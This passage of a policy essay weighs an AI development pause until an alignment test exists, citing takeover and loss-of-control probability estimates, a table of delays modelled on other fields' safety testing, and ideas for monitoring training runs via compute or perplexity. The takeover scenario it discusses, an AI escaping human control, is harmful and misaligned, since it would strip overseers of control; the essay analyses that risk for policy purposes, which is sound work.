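He bases the call on a high estimate of the danger. If companies built AI as fast as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%, though he expects them to go more slowly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his caveat that any such number is a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

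The AI Futures Project would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The next table shows how long such a delay would have to last if a legislature adopted an alignment mandate on 1 January 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive at the end of that year.

| If the usable test took as long as | Test ready | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Mid-2027 | None |
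| The older fields, once the missing test became a problem | Late 2030 to early 2033 | About 3 to 5 years |
| Drugs | 2034 | 6.6 years |
| Aviation software | 2039 | 11.4 years |
| Nuclear power | 2043 | 15.8 years |

Amodei's one or two years would be too short for any row that needs a delay. The proposals from Christiano and the AI Futures Project have no fixed length, so they could last long enough, but only if governments and companies kept to them for years. A one-year delay in passing the mandate would cancel out a one-year pause.

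Uncertain forecasts also make the benefit of a short delay look modest. Adding two years to every date in Brendan Halstead's August forecast, which Lifland and colleagues published, raises the chance that the test comes first from 43% to about 51%. Without the car case, the chance rises only from 30% to 34%. These gains may be underestimates, because the calculation probably gives too much weight to late arrival dates. If AI tripled the pace of research, as in the invented example above, a mandate adopted in January 2027 would produce a test by 2031, and two extra years would help much more.

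Opponents of a slowdown can argue that it would mean forgoing useful systems while rivals keep going. Christiano himself sees risks in declining to use AI while other companies and countries use it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but sees no credible near-term route to human extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. If he is right, or if superhuman researchers are as far off as Ramez Naam's figures suggest, a pause in 2027 would give up a lot and prevent little harm.

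Anthropic's automated researchers ran on an existing model, which would remain available during a pause on training new ones. The objection some opponents might add, that a pause would deprive safety researchers of better AI tools, is therefore weaker.

A limit on the pace of development would also need a test, though probably one that is easier to write than a test of alignment. Carpenter and Ezell note that large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to detect them. In November, OpenAI proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Neither measure would capture all improvements, since developers also improve models in later stages of training.

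Ending a pause would be harder. A pause with a fixed end date would expire whether or not anyone had learned how to verify alignment. A pause that lasted until alignment had improved substantially would need someone to judge when that had happened, and companies and governments would have no agreed way to do so without an accepted test.
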